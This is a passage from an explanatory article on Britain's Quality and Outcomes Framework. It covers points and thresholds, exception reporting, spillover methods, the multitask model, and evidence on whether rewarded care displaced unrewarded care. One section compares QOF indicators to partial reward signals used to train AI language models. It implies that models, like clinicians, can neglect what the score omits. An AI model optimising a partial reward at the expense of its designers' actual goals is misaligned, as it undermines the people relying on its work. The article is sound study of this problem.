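# Healthcare pay-for-performance, its effects on unrewarded care, and what they imply for AI training

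## How pay-for-performance works and how its side effects are measured

Pay-for-performance pays doctors, clinics and hospitals partly according to their scores on set measures of quality. Health services in many countries use it, usually on top of ordinary funding. The measures never cover the whole job. A family doctor may earn money for recording a diabetic patient's blood pressure but nothing for weighing a patient with arthritis. Much of the research on these schemes is therefore about what happens to unrewarded care. Doctors might neglect it, it might improve along with the rewarded care, or it might hardly change. Researchers have argued for all three outcomes, often with evidence from the same British scheme.

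### The Quality and Outcomes Framework

That scheme is the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which began across the UK in April 2004. British general practices are mostly small, owned by their doctors, and under contract to the publicly funded National Health Service (NHS). The QOF ties part of a practice's income to its results on a list of indicators, which are defined measures of care such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure the practice recorded in the past 15 months. The early scheme had 76 clinical indicators and another 70 for practice organisation and patient experience (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*). Up to 25% of family doctors' income depended on these indicators. The designers kept the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things.

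Joining was voluntary, but the payments were large enough that almost every practice did (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015, *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*). The government launched the scheme nationwide without first testing it in an experiment. The scheme was partly a pay deal. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargain in which practices would deliver better care and the government would raise their income, at a time when both sides were worried about low morale and recruitment.

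The QOF still exists but has shrunk. By 2022–23 it supplied about 8% of practice income in England, though it still cost £769 million (Srai, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025, *General practice characteristics associated with pay-for-performance in the UK*). Scotland has left the programme, which the doctors' union, the BMA, describes in *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) as covering England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

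### From a blood pressure reading to a payment

Practices earn points, and the NHS turns points into money. Each indicator carries a maximum number of points, a lower threshold and an upper threshold. A practice at or below the lower threshold earns nothing, and a practice above the upper one earns no more than the maximum. Between the two, points rise in a straight line. The formula appears in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026):

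points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

One of the original diabetes indicators, DM12, measured the percentage of diabetic patients whose last blood pressure reading was 145/85 or less. *Diabetes and the new GMS contract* (Kenny, 2004), a family doctor's guide for colleagues facing the new rules, lists it at 17 points, with thresholds of 25% and 55%. If a practice has 200 diabetic patients and grounds to exclude 20 of them, 180 remain. If 81 of those (45%) meet the target, the practice is two thirds of the way from 25% to 55%, so it earns two thirds of the 17 points, or 11.3. At the £75 a point that Kenny uses, that is £850.

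The NHS then adjusts the sum for the size of the practice and for how common the disease is among its patients. The original rules used the square root of the disease's prevalence, so a practice with twice the national rate of diabetes received about 1.4 times the money for what might be twice the work. A point was worth £125 in 2007, and Doran and colleagues calculate that the maximum of 1,000 points was then worth £31,000 per doctor. For 2026/27 a point is worth £227.95, according to Jamie in *Making the most of QOF 2026/27*, but only 582 points are on offer. The lower thresholds all started at 25%. An article on Diabetes on the Net dates their increase to 2006–07, so other accounts of the early scheme, including that of Doran and colleagues, give 40% as the usual lower threshold.

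The right to exclude patients, which the early rules called exception reporting, is meant to spare doctors from chasing targets that would harm someone. Kenny gives the example of Hilda, a 59-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure who developed gout on one drug and swelling on another, and who cannot take a third. Her doctor can remove her from the blood pressure indicator and keep her in the others. Other grounds for exclusion included terminal illness, allergy, informed refusal and repeated failure to answer invitations. Excluding patients can also raise a practice's score and payment. If none of the 20 patients in the example had controlled blood pressure and the practice had kept them in, its score would have been 40.5% and its payment about £659, which is £191 less than with them excluded.

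Thresholds also leave some work unrewarded within a rewarded indicator. Under the current rules for a toddler's first measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, points start at 86% coverage. A practice that raised its coverage from 50% to 60% earned nothing for it until 2026, when NHS England added a second route that pays for improvement. At the upper end, once the practice in the diabetes example has 99 of its 180 patients under control, it earns nothing extra for getting more under control.

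The payment calculation relies entirely on codes in patients' records, which software extracts as they stand on 31 March each year. It therefore measures recorded quality, which can differ from the quality of care patients received. For example, if a doctor checks a patient's feet but does not code the check, it does not count towards payment.

### Processes, treatments and intermediate outcomes

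Indicators differ in what they reward doctors for. A process indicator rewards doing or recording something. DM11, for example, paid for having a blood pressure reading on file, whatever the reading was. A treatment indicator rewards a prescription or a vaccination. DM15 paid for giving a particular class of drug to diabetic patients with signs of kidney damage. An intermediate-outcome indicator, such as DM12, rewards a result in the patient's body, in this case controlled blood pressure. The outcome is called "intermediate" because the main reason to control blood pressure is that it helps to prevent strokes and heart attacks.

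The original prices reflected the difference in difficulty. DM11 carried 3 points between thresholds of 25% and 90%. Between the thresholds, the invented practice would earn just under £2 for each extra patient under DM11, against nearly £24 under DM12. Doctors also excluded fewer patients from measurement indicators (an average of 3% in 2005–06) than from treatment indicators (13%), which Doran and colleagues give as a reason for analysing the two separately.

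Ho and colleagues further divide processes into simple and complex ones. Simple processes, such as taking blood pressure, can be done in any consultation. Complex ones, such as screening the eyes of diabetic patients, usually need a separate appointment or service. They also warn that intermediate outcomes can be misleading, because QOF rules count a missing reading as a failed target. A practice that merely records more readings will therefore appear to control blood pressure in more patients.

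Doran and colleagues found no intermediate outcomes that the QOF had left unrewarded, so their comparison of rewarded and unrewarded care covers only measurement and prescribing. Medical records also have no code for whether a doctor listened properly or spotted something unexpected, so studies that count codes can't measure these parts of care.

### Spillovers

A spillover is a good or bad effect of an incentive on tasks or patients it does not target. In *Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation*, Francetic, Meacock and colleagues (2022) sort spillovers with a scheme they call INTENTS. Its two criteria are whether policymakers meant to change the affected outcome and whether they targeted the affected person or organisation.

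- **Within-unit spillover:** an unintended effect on a target of the policy. The QOF paid practices to record smoking status for patients with certain diagnoses, and practices also recorded more of those patients' weight and drinking, which earned nothing.
- **Between-unit spillover:** the intended effect, but on someone outside the target group. Practices also recorded smoking and other specified risk factors more often for patients without the diagnoses.
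- **Diagonal spillover:** an unintended effect on someone outside the target group. More recording of weight among patients without the diagnoses would count. Francetic and colleagues offer that only as a hypothetical case for the QOF, but they cite American research in which changes to the fees paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, affected care for patients with other insurance.

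The labels depend on what counts as the unit. These QOF examples treat groups of patients as the units. If the practice were the unit, all three examples would be within-unit, because the same doctors provided all the care.

Pay-for-performance can affect unrewarded work in two opposite ways. Displacement is a negative spillover in which effort or resources move from unrewarded to rewarded work. For example, a nurse who spends the afternoon on smoking records has less time for everything else. In joint production, the same input serves both kinds of work. A nurse who is already seeing a patient about smoking can also ask about drinking with almost no extra effort.

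Published studies are not a reliable measure of how often either kind of spillover happens. Of the 122 studies that Francetic and colleagues reviewed, 98 reported a statistically significant spillover. They take this to mean that researchers tend to discuss spillovers when they find one, and seldom plan to test for them.

### Care never rewarded and care no longer rewarded

Unrewarded care is either never rewarded, meaning that no indicator in the scheme has paid for it, or formerly rewarded, meaning that the scheme once paid for it but no longer does. The QOF has produced a lot of formerly rewarded care, mainly by dropping many indicators in 2014 and, in Scotland, all of them in 2016.

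The same test can be rewarded for some patients and unrewarded for others. The early QOF paid for measuring cholesterol in patients with heart disease but not in patients who only had high blood pressure. To measure the unrewarded testing separately, Doran and colleagues had to exclude patients with high blood pressure who also had heart disease.

Unrewarded care can fall after payments for other care begin, and rewarded care can fall after its own payments end. These falls follow from different events, so one is not evidence about the other. Suppose practices start earning money for diabetes care and then do fewer unrewarded blood tests on patients with high blood pressure. If the payments caused the drop, it is a spillover, and displacement is the obvious explanation to consider. Now suppose the NHS stops paying for diabetic foot checks and the number recorded falls. That fall is a direct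 effect of removing the reward, and it could happen in a practice where no effort had ever moved from one task to another. Conversely, payments could displace a lot of other work while they last, and the rewarded tasks could still continue at the same level afterwards, out of habit or because the reminder system is still running.

Ho and colleagues note that recorded quality was stable before the withdrawals they studied, so a later drop is fairly easy to interpret. But most care was already improving when the QOF began, so estimating its effect requires deciding how much further care would have improved without it. Formerly rewarded care has its own recording problem. Before the QOF, practices did not routinely record the pregnancy advice they gave women with epilepsy. When the payment for it ended, a collapse in the figures might have meant only that doctors had gone back to giving the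 advice without coding it.

### Two ways of estimating an effect

To tell whether payments changed anything, researchers must estimate what would have happened without them. They could do this by randomly choosing which practices get paid, but that was not possible with the QOF, so most of the evidence comes from two substitutes for randomization.

The first is interrupted time series analysis. The researcher fits a trend to several measurements from before the change and extends it forward. The estimated effect is the gap between this projected trend and what practices went on to record. In the simplest version, as Kontopantelis and colleagues describe it, a regression estimates the slope before the change, the jump when the change takes effect and the difference in slope afterwards.

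In an invented example, a region's practices give some arthritis patients a yearly pain review, which no one pays for. Payments for other kinds of care begin after year 3.

| Year | Patients reviewed | Projected trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | |
| 2 | 54% | | |
| 3 | 58% | | |
| 4 | 63% | 62% | +1 |
| 5 | 65% | 66% | −1 |
| 6 | 67% | 70% | −3 |

The average review rate rises from 54% before the payments to 65% after, an improvement of 11 percentage points. Compared with the projected trend, however, the estimated effect is a gain of one point in the first year of payments and a loss of three points by the third (year 6), even though more patients get a review in year 6 than in any earlier year.

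Real indicators have also risen while falling below their earlier trend. In the practices that Doran and colleagues studied, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record, which the QOF did not pay for, rose from 46.0% in 2002–03 to 78.4% in 2006–07. The earlier trend pointed to 91.4%. They estimated a shortfall of 9.9 points, which is smaller than the simple difference because they worked on a transformed scale. Cholesterol testing in diabetic patients, which did earn points, also fell short, rising from 75.5% to 92.8% over the same years against a projection of 96.3%. "Below trend" therefore describes the pace of improvement and does not mean that patients got less care than before.

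The method is valid only if the old trend would have continued without the incentives and nothing else affected it. Doran and colleagues could not test this because the QOF started everywhere at once, which left no practices without incentive payments for comparison.

Where a comparison group does exist, researchers can use the second design, difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group with the new payments and subtracts the change over the same period in a group without them:

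effect = (paid group after − paid group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose a neighbouring region has no payments, and its pain reviews run at 44%, 48% and 52% in years 1 to 3, then 55%, 57% and 59% in years 4 to 6. Between year 3 and year 6, the paid region gained 9 points and its neighbour gained 7, so the estimated effect is plus 2. The first method gave minus 3 for the same patients and the same care. Both calculations are correct. Improvement slowed in both regions, which counts as an effect of the payments under the first method, while the second treats it as the result of something the regions shared. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of a change in Irish hospital funding, describes removing the effect of events that hit both groups at once as the design's main advantage.

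Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends. Under the standard definition, given in *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), this means that the two groups would have followed parallel paths if neither had received the treatment. Researchers usually check that the groups moved together beforehand, as the invented regions did. This check is reassuring but proves less than people often think, because trends can be parallel before a policy and diverge after it for unrelated reasons, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) stresses.

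A payment scheme for English hospitals began in 2008 in the north-west only, so Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014) could compare death rates in the region's 24 hospitals with those in 137 hospitals elsewhere. The scheme covered three of the eight conditions they studied, and death rates for the other five indicate what happened to unrewarded care in the same hospitals. Researchers can also combine the designs. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compares the same indicators in Scotland, which left the QOF, and England, which kept it, over the three years before and the three years after Scotland left.

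Choosing a comparison group is especially difficult in studies of spillover. Francetic and colleagues warn that a programme may still affect people or services outside it, which makes them a poor comparison. Comparing a practice's rewarded care with its unrewarded care has this problem. If rewarded care rises by 8 points and unrewarded care drops by 2 because staff have moved to rewarded care, the subtraction gives an effect of 10 points, which counts the harm to unrewarded care as extra benefit.

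### Training an AI model on a score

AI developers also reward models for performance on a measure, though not with money. A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by training the model to predict text. Later, they have it produce many answers to a task, score each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. They repeat this many times. The score, or reward, may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that predicts which answers those people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Like QOF points, these scores are partial metrics, meaning they capture only some of what their designers want. Tests show whether code gives the right result in the cases someone thought to include,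 but they may not measure whether another programmer could read it. A person comparing two medical answers can judge which is clearer without being able to tell which is true.

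## The view that rewarded care displaces unrewarded care

Family doctors can't fit everything into a short appointment. People who hold the displacement view expect that once the NHS pays for some of the work, doctors will make time for it by cutting back on the rest. In a survey before the QOF began, nearly a third of a random national sample of English family doctors thought that care for acute conditions would get worse as practices improved their care for chronic ones. *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance* (Kaarbøe and Siciliani, 2008) describes this survey and adds that doctors were less likely to hold this opinion in a follow-up survey after the scheme had started.

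### The multitask model

The theory behind the worry comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that so many people earn a fixed wage because most jobs contain several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. In earlier models, the employer usually wanted one thing from a worker, and the main drawback of paying by results was that the worker's income came to depend partly on luck, which most workers dislike. That drawback alone did not explain why bonuses were so rare. When a job has several tasks, a bonus for the measurable ones changes how workers divide their attention, as well as how hard they work.

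Their leading example is a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. The critics concluded that a flat salary would be better than a bonus based on the part of teaching that tests can measure.

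Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. Delays are common and infuriating, yet contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Suppose the homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which cannot be measured in a contract, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then pays a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. A builder on a flat fee doesn't care how that work is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes, but one offered a bonus for speed will put all their effort into speed.

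Medicine has the same mixture of tasks. A payer can count blood tests but cannot easily tell whether a doctor explained the results well. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives on the Outcomes* adds that doctors and hospitals treat many patients at once with strictly limited time and resources, so effort can shift between patients as well as between tasks. Eggleston (2005) built a health care version of the model in *Multitasking and mixed systems for provider payment*. In her version, paying for the measurable kind of quality raises it but may lower the other kind, so patients could end up better or worse off. She takes this as a further argument for mixed payment, in which part of a provider's income is a fixed sum per patient.

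### A worked example

The conditions for displacement are easiest to see in a small version of the model. A doctor chooses how much effort to put into paid care, e₁, and unpaid care, e₂, so as to maximise

(b + v)e₁ + v·e₂ − [½e₁² + ½e₂² + γ·e₁·e₂]

Here b is the payment for each unit of paid care. The doctor also cares about patients, and v is the value she places on each unit of care, paid or unpaid, for their sake. Without this concern she would have little reason to do unpaid work. The expression in square brackets is the burden of her effort, in tiredness and lost evenings. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort adds more to this burden than the one before. The last term contains γ (gamma), a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much doing more of one task makes the other harder. The tasks compete if γ is positive and make each other easier if it is negative.

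The doctor does best by increasing each kind of effort until the next unit would cost her as much as it is worth to her:

b + v = e₁ + γe₂

v = e₂ + γe₁

The second equation gives e₂ = v − γe₁. Putting that into the first gives e₁ = [b + v − γv]/(1 − γ²), and therefore

e₂ = [v − γ(b + v)]/(1 − γ²)

The payment appears in this last formula only as −γb, so the sign of γ alone determines whether a bonus for paid care lowers or raises unpaid care. In the table, v is 1 and the payment rises from 0 to 0.4.

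| γ | Paid effort, b = 0 | Paid effort, b = 0.4 | Unpaid effort, b = 0 | Unpaid effort, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0 (tasks unrelated) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.27 |

In the top row, the doctor's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.60, but her unpaid work still falls by 40%, so displacement doesn't require a fixed working day. It also needn't leave patients worse off overall. They gain 0.53 units of paid care and lose 0.27 units of unpaid care, which is a net benefit if they value the two equally. In general, each extra unit of paid effort changes unpaid effort by −γ units.

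At γ = 1, the cost depends only on the total, e₁ + e₂, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example. Even a tiny bonus then makes the doctor stop providing unrewarded care completely. At γ = 0.5, she stops completely only when the bonus reaches 1, which equals the value she places on the care itself.

The example also treats v as fixed. Being paid for a task might weaken the doctor's wish to do it for its own sake, which economists call motivation crowding-out. If her motivation for other work weakened too, v would fall and she would provide less unrewarded care, even if the two tasks did not compete for time. A drop in unrewarded care is therefore not enough alone to distinguish crowding-out from competition for time.

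A payer who believes in displacement still has to decide how much to offer. Kaarbøe and Siciliani derive a rule for the best payment when only one kind of care is measurable:

best payment = benefit of a unit of paid care + benefit of a unit of unpaid care × (change in unpaid care ÷ change in paid care)

In the small model, the ratio at the end is −γ. If a unit of either kind of care is worth 1 to patients, the best payment is 1 − γ, or 0.5 when γ = 0.5, 1 when γ = 0 and 1.5 when γ = −0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same expression for a task the payer can measure perfectly, and a lower payment when measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

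So competition between tasks is usually a reason to pay less for the measured one, and only sometimes a reason to pay nothing. Kaarbøe and Siciliani find that the payer should offer no bonus when the unmeasured care matters much more to patients and the tasks compete strongly. But if the measured care is very valuable and the unmeasured care drops quickly to its minimum anyway, they find that the payer should offer the full value of the measured care and accept the loss of unmeasured care.

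### Why the theory leaves the sign open

Economists often cite Holmstrom and Milgrom as having shown that bonuses displace unmeasured work, though most of their paper assumes that a worker draws on a single pool of attention, which they acknowledge guarantees some reallocation. Earlier in the paper, they also allow for tasks that make each other easier. They show that a bonus for test scores becomes more attractive if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking.

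Kaarbøe and Siciliani allow for both possibilities and add another way for unpaid care to fall. One task may make another less useful to the patient, even if the two don't compete for the doctor's time. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is already under control with tablets may gain less from a long conversation about salt. A doctor who cares about patients would then cut the conversation even if she had plenty of time for it. In their model, payment lowers unpaid care when this effect and any competition for time together outweigh the ways the tasks help each other. However, they think it more plausible that different kinds of quality make each other more useful to patients.

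People who hold the displacement view therefore expect γ to be positive in ordinary practice, because staff hours are limited in the short run and the QOF payments were large. The scheme also put prompts on doctors' screens during consultations, which Doran and colleagues list among the features that may have worsened neglect of other care. They also list features that may have limited it, such as the large number of indicators and the absence of fines. The sign could also differ between pairs of tasks at the same practice. Staff who spend an hour phoning patients about paid flu jabs have an hour less for other calls, but a blood sample taken for a paid test can also be used for an unpaid one. Data are needed to show which kind of case is more common.

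### The evidence from 19 never-rewarded indicators

The most important evidence for displacement under the QOF comes from Doran and colleagues. They used records from 148 English practices that had supplied data continuously from 2000 to 2007. They randomly selected 4,500 patients from each practice, or included every patient if the practice had fewer, for a total of 653,500. The practices resembled the national average in their patients' age, sex and deprivation, but were somewhat larger than average and scored slightly better on the QOF.

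The team began with 428 possible indicators, drawn from published sets and national guidelines. They dropped any that did not apply to every practice or that they could not measure from the records. They also dropped any for which the medical evidence, the coding rules or the electronic reporting of laboratory results had changed substantially during the study, and any that the QOF had added or removed after its first year. This left 42 indicators, of which 23 were rewarded from the start and 19 were never rewarded. This selection removes many rival explanations for a change in the figures, but the small set that remains may not represent the rest of a doctor's work.

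The projected trends come from the three years up to March 2003. The team left out 2003–04, when practices knew the targets but could not yet earn anything from them. The table gives each group's average gap from projection, in percentage points, in the first and third years of payment.

| Group | Indicators | Year 1 (2004–05) | Year 3 (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, measurement | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
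| Rewarded, prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Never rewarded, measurement | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Never rewarded, prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, never-rewarded care showed no overall change from its trend, and the small gaps in the table could be due to chance. By the third year, seven of the nine measurement indicators were significantly below projection and one was above it. Four of the ten prescribing indicators were also below, and one was above.

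The shortfalls in testing were large enough to matter. Patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, should have their cholesterol checked. The share with a recent check rose from 30.7% in 2002–03 to 53.7% in 2006–07, but it would have reached 63.8% if the earlier trend had continued. Thyroid testing for patients with dementia was 6.4 points below its trend, and blood glucose testing for patients with high blood pressure was 9.9 points below. The blood glucose shortfall is hard to explain if paid and unpaid work usually go together, because practices were already earning money for checking these patients' blood pressure, so many of them were coming in anyway.

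Weighing patients with osteoarthritis did best of the unpaid measurements. The rate rose from 57.2% to 76.7% and finished 11.6 points above projection on the study's adjusted scale. Weighing someone takes a minute and a set of scales, whereas a glucose test needs a blood sample and a laboratory. The contrast suggests that γ may depend on how much extra work the unpaid task needs, but two indicators are weak evidence.

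Six of the ten never-rewarded prescribing indicators concerned avoiding harm, for example by not giving beta blockers (a type of heart drug) to people with asthma. Doran and colleagues raise the possibility that the QOF, which mostly rewarded doctors for doing things, drew attention away from patient safety, but their results give little support to this idea. Only one of the six indicators was significantly below projection, by 0.3 points. Another, the share of patients with coughs, colds and similar infections who did not get antibiotics, was 8.2 points above projection. It had been falling before the QOF and then stopped falling. Four of the six started above 94%, which left little room for improvement.

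The large prescribing shortfalls were all in treatments doctors were supposed to give, rather than drugs they were supposed to avoid. Drug treatment for osteoporosis was 12.8 points below projection, pneumococcal vaccination for people who had lost their spleen was 5.8 points below, and flu vaccination for patients with congestive heart disease was 5.2 points below. The group average of −1.7 points doesn't show this difference. The pattern fits well with a narrower version of the displacement view, in which rewarded care mainly displaces work that requires someone to find the patient and do something. Leaving a drug off a prescription takes little effort, so there is little to displace.

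Hardly any unrewarded care actually declined. Measurement that was never rewarded improved by another 6.3 points between the first and third years, compared with 1.9 points for rewarded measurement. Vaccination of people without a spleen was one of the few exceptions. It fell from 28.9% in 2002–03 to 26.9% in 2006–07, but the sample included only about 500 such patients.

### Problems of timing and projection

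The timing of the results fits the simple model badly. In the model, unpaid effort falls as soon as the payment starts, and it falls most when paid effort rises most. But rewarded measurement rose most in the first year, when never-rewarded measurement did not change. The shortfall in unrewarded care appeared only in the third year, when the lead in rewarded care had shrunk to 3.9 points, and the shortfall was larger than that lead. In the worked example, the loss of unpaid effort is always smaller than the gain in paid effort, because γ is below 1. The comparison is rough because percentage points of recorded tests are not units of effort, but a single fixed γ does not produce this pattern.

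A defender of the displacement view can reasonably reply that if much of the first-year rise was quick record-keeping, it would have displaced very little other care. Five of the six indicators that rose most consisted of recording whether a patient smoked, and Doran and colleagues suggest that some practices may already have been asking the question without writing down the answer.

The later shortfall is harder to explain, but one plausible cause is that practices delayed organizing unrewarded care. Care improves partly because somebody draws up a list of patients and sets up a way of calling them in. A practice that spent 2004 and 2005 doing this for rewarded conditions might have postponed it for the others, and the effect of the delay would grow over several years. Doran and colleagues similarly suggest that practices may have come to focus on patients who brought in rewards. They had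 no data on how staff spent their time, however, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

By the third year, six of the 23 rewarded indicators were significantly below their own projections. Practices were being paid for these six, so a shortfall against projection isn't always a sign of displacement. But relative to projection, never-rewarded care did significantly worse than rewarded care in both measurement and prescribing, and that difference favours displacement.

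Doran and colleagues also tested their method on the years before the QOF. They used the first two years of data to predict the third and found only small errors in all four groups, which makes it less likely that the groups were already diverging before the payments. But the test covered only one year, while the projections for 2006–07 extend four years past the last data point, and researchers dispute whether the old trends would have held that long.

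In their 2025 review of the QOF, Ho and colleagues report that never-rewarded care was a median of 1.9 points below trend after three years. This figure summarises the same 19 indicators from Doran and colleagues, so it is not a second confirmation. The median is the result for one of those indicators, flu vaccination for patients with chronic kidney disease, whose shortfall was not statistically significant on its own. Of the 30 studies that met the review's criteria, Ho and colleagues identify only the one by Doran and colleagues as having measured unrewarded indicators. They still think displacement probably happened more widely, because the QOF operated in a health service short of resources. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests more on the theory and on interviews with staff than on further measurements.

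### What staff said about their attention

The interviews cover parts of care that have no code in the medical record. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care* (Khan, Rudoler and colleagues, 2020) brings together 18 qualitative studies of the QOF, published between 2008 and 2018, in which researchers interviewed or observed doctors, nurses, healthcare assistants, managers and administrators.

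Some staff described displacement much as an economist would. One said that time was limited and people had to concentrate on whatever brought in money. This person said of other work, "if you don't have the time, then it's going to be ignored automatically". Another pointed out that the practice spent a lot of time on home visits, which earned no points.

Others described a change within the consultation. The QOF paid practices to measure the severity of depression, and many used a standard questionnaire called the PHQ-9. One clinician said, "I'm treating the score, not the patient." Another complained that working through set questions on a computer template made it harder to build rapport. Khan and colleagues conclude that standardised care narrowed the focus of consultations and left less time for the wider context of a patient's illness. If so, doctors may have spent as long with patients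 as before but given less attention to the problems they came about.

One member of staff, however, described dealing with the patient's own problem first and turning to the boxes at the end if it seemed appropriate. Some staff also thought that the QOF had directed attention to areas that practices had neglected, and that patients were benefiting. In one of the 18 studies, doctors saw no threat to most of the attributes they associate with professionalism.

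The interviews also show that nurses and assistants did much of the QOF work while the money went to the practice, which several nurses resented. The model assumes a doctor who is paid for her own effort, but for these staff b was often zero. If their unrewarded work suffered, it was probably because the partners, who owned the practice and whose income was at stake, had reorganised the staff's day. Management decisions could then displace unrewarded care even if no nurse wanted to neglect it.

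This evidence helps explain how displacement could happen, but it is weak evidence of how much occurred. The interviewees were recalling changes over several years, without a comparison group, and were likely to remember consultations where a template interfered better than those where it made no difference. Still, clinicians described the same pressures in many separate studies, and some were criticising a scheme that had raised their own income.

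### Seeing the same doctor

Patients also value continuity of care, which means seeing the same doctor or nurse over time, but the clinical indicators did not reward it. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care in England*, studied care at two points before the QOF and two points after. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, patients' survey answers showed that continuity worsened after the scheme began, by an amount that was statistically significant but small in absolute terms. Because this measurement came from patients rather than the practices' own records, changes in how doctors coded care can't explain it.

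Most staff in the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed also felt that the 2004 changes had damaged continuity and the tradition of treating the whole person. They said this happened because practices hired more staff and gave nurses the routine work on chronic disease, so each patient saw more people.

That reorganisation resembles a remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, which is to put the measurable tasks into one job and the hard-to-measure tasks into another, so that a bonus for the first doesn't draw attention away from the second. A nurse who runs the diabetes clinic can work towards targets without taking time from the doctor's other patients. But neither job includes responsibility for continuity of care. A patient who sees the nurse about diabetes and whichever doctor is free about everything else may be treated well each time and still have nobody who knows their whole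 history. Splitting the work may have protected some kinds of unrewarded care while reducing continuity.

The loss of continuity was not the same for everyone. Some nurses said that continuity had become a new part of their work, because patients with asthma or diabetes now came back to the same nurse instead of seeing a series of doctors. The indicators may also not have caused all of the loss. Staff complained about separate targets for quick appointments, which led practices to insist on same-day booking and made it harder for patients to wait for the doctor they knew. The appointment targets and the QOF arrived in the same period of reform, so a survey of patients before and after can't separate their effects.

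## The view that unrewarded care improves alongside rewarded care

The QOF brought in money that practices could spend on more staff hours, whereas people who expect displacement usually picture those hours as fixed. *Record rewards* (Sutton, Elder and colleagues, 2008) reports that practices in Scotland received £134.5 million from the QOF in 2005/06, or about £27 per resident. A nurse hired with that money can also see patients whose care earns nothing, so people who hold this second view expect unrewarded care to rise along with rewarded care.

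### Three ways for paid work to help unpaid work

The first is joint production. Suppose a practice invites a man with heart disease for a paid blood pressure check. Finding, inviting and booking him takes ten minutes of staff time. Asking how much he drinks, which earns the practice nothing, adds one minute to the visit, but calling him in only to ask that would take eleven. A nurse who thinks the question is worth five minutes of her time would not invite him just to ask it, but she will ask it once he is there. Joint production can only help patients who come in for paid care, and only with tasks that fit into the visit.

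Learning works through the habits of staff. The QOF paid for recording the weight of diabetic patients, and a nurse who has done this several hundred times knows which code to use and how to raise the subject. She may then do the same for patients whose weight the practice isn't paid to record. This may partly explain why, in the research by Doran and colleagues, the rate of weighing patients with osteoarthritis rose above its earlier trend. Learning can improve care for people who have none of the diseases covered by the payments, but it probably helps most with tasks that resemble the paid ones.

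The third route is shared investment. To earn its diabetes payments, a practice needs a register of its diabetic patients, a system for calling them in, software to record the results and someone to run the clinic. Suppose the recall system costs £5,000 to set up and £200 to extend to another disease. If the practice values yearly reviews for its arthritis patients at £1,000, it would not build the system for them alone. But once the diabetes payments have justified the £5,000, it is worth spending another £200 to include arthritis. Software can serve a second group of patients without serving the first any less, but hiring a nurse helps unrewarded care only until her clinics are full.

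If these three routes together outweigh the competition for time, γ in the multitask model is negative, and raising the payment for one task leads providers to do more of the other as well.

Published research on health policy gives this view some support. The review by Francetic and colleagues includes 55 studies of unintended effects on the people or organisations that a policy targeted. The effects were favourable in 35 studies and unfavourable in nine. However, the studies cover training programmes and insurance reforms as well as payment schemes, so the count is only weak evidence about pay-for-performance.

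### Five risk factors in 315 Scottish practices

The best evidence for this view under the QOF comes from Sutton and colleagues, who used the records of 391,323 patients aged 45 or over at 315 Scottish practices from 2000/1 to 2005/6. Practices earned QOF payments in the last two of those years. For each patient and year, the team checked whether the practice had recorded each of five risk factors: blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index (BMI) and alcohol consumption.

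To decide which checks were unpaid for patients with several diseases, the team grouped each patient under only the first diagnosis in the list below that applied.

| Patient group | Blood pressure | Smoking | Cholesterol | BMI | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | paid | paid | paid | paid | recommended |
| Coronary heart disease | paid | paid | paid | recommended | recommended |
| Stroke | paid | paid | paid | unpaid | unpaid |
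| High blood pressure | paid | paid | unpaid | recommended | recommended |
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | unpaid | paid | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid |
| None of these ("untargeted") | paid | paid | unpaid | unpaid | unpaid |

All 315 practices had volunteered for a quality programme that supplied on-screen templates for recording care. The "recommended" checks are those that the templates included but the QOF did not pay for.

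The team then estimated the chance that a practice would record a given risk factor for a given patient in a given year. They allowed for the patient's age and sex, for the general rise in recording from year to year, and for the fact that practices record some risk factors more often than others and check some groups of patients more thoroughly. They also allowed for whether the practice had recorded the same thing for the same patient a year earlier. For comparison they used the three unpaid checks in the bottom row, on the assumption that the QOF did not affect them. In outline, the calculation is

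spillover = rise in unpaid checks on targeted patients − rise in unpaid checks on untargeted patients

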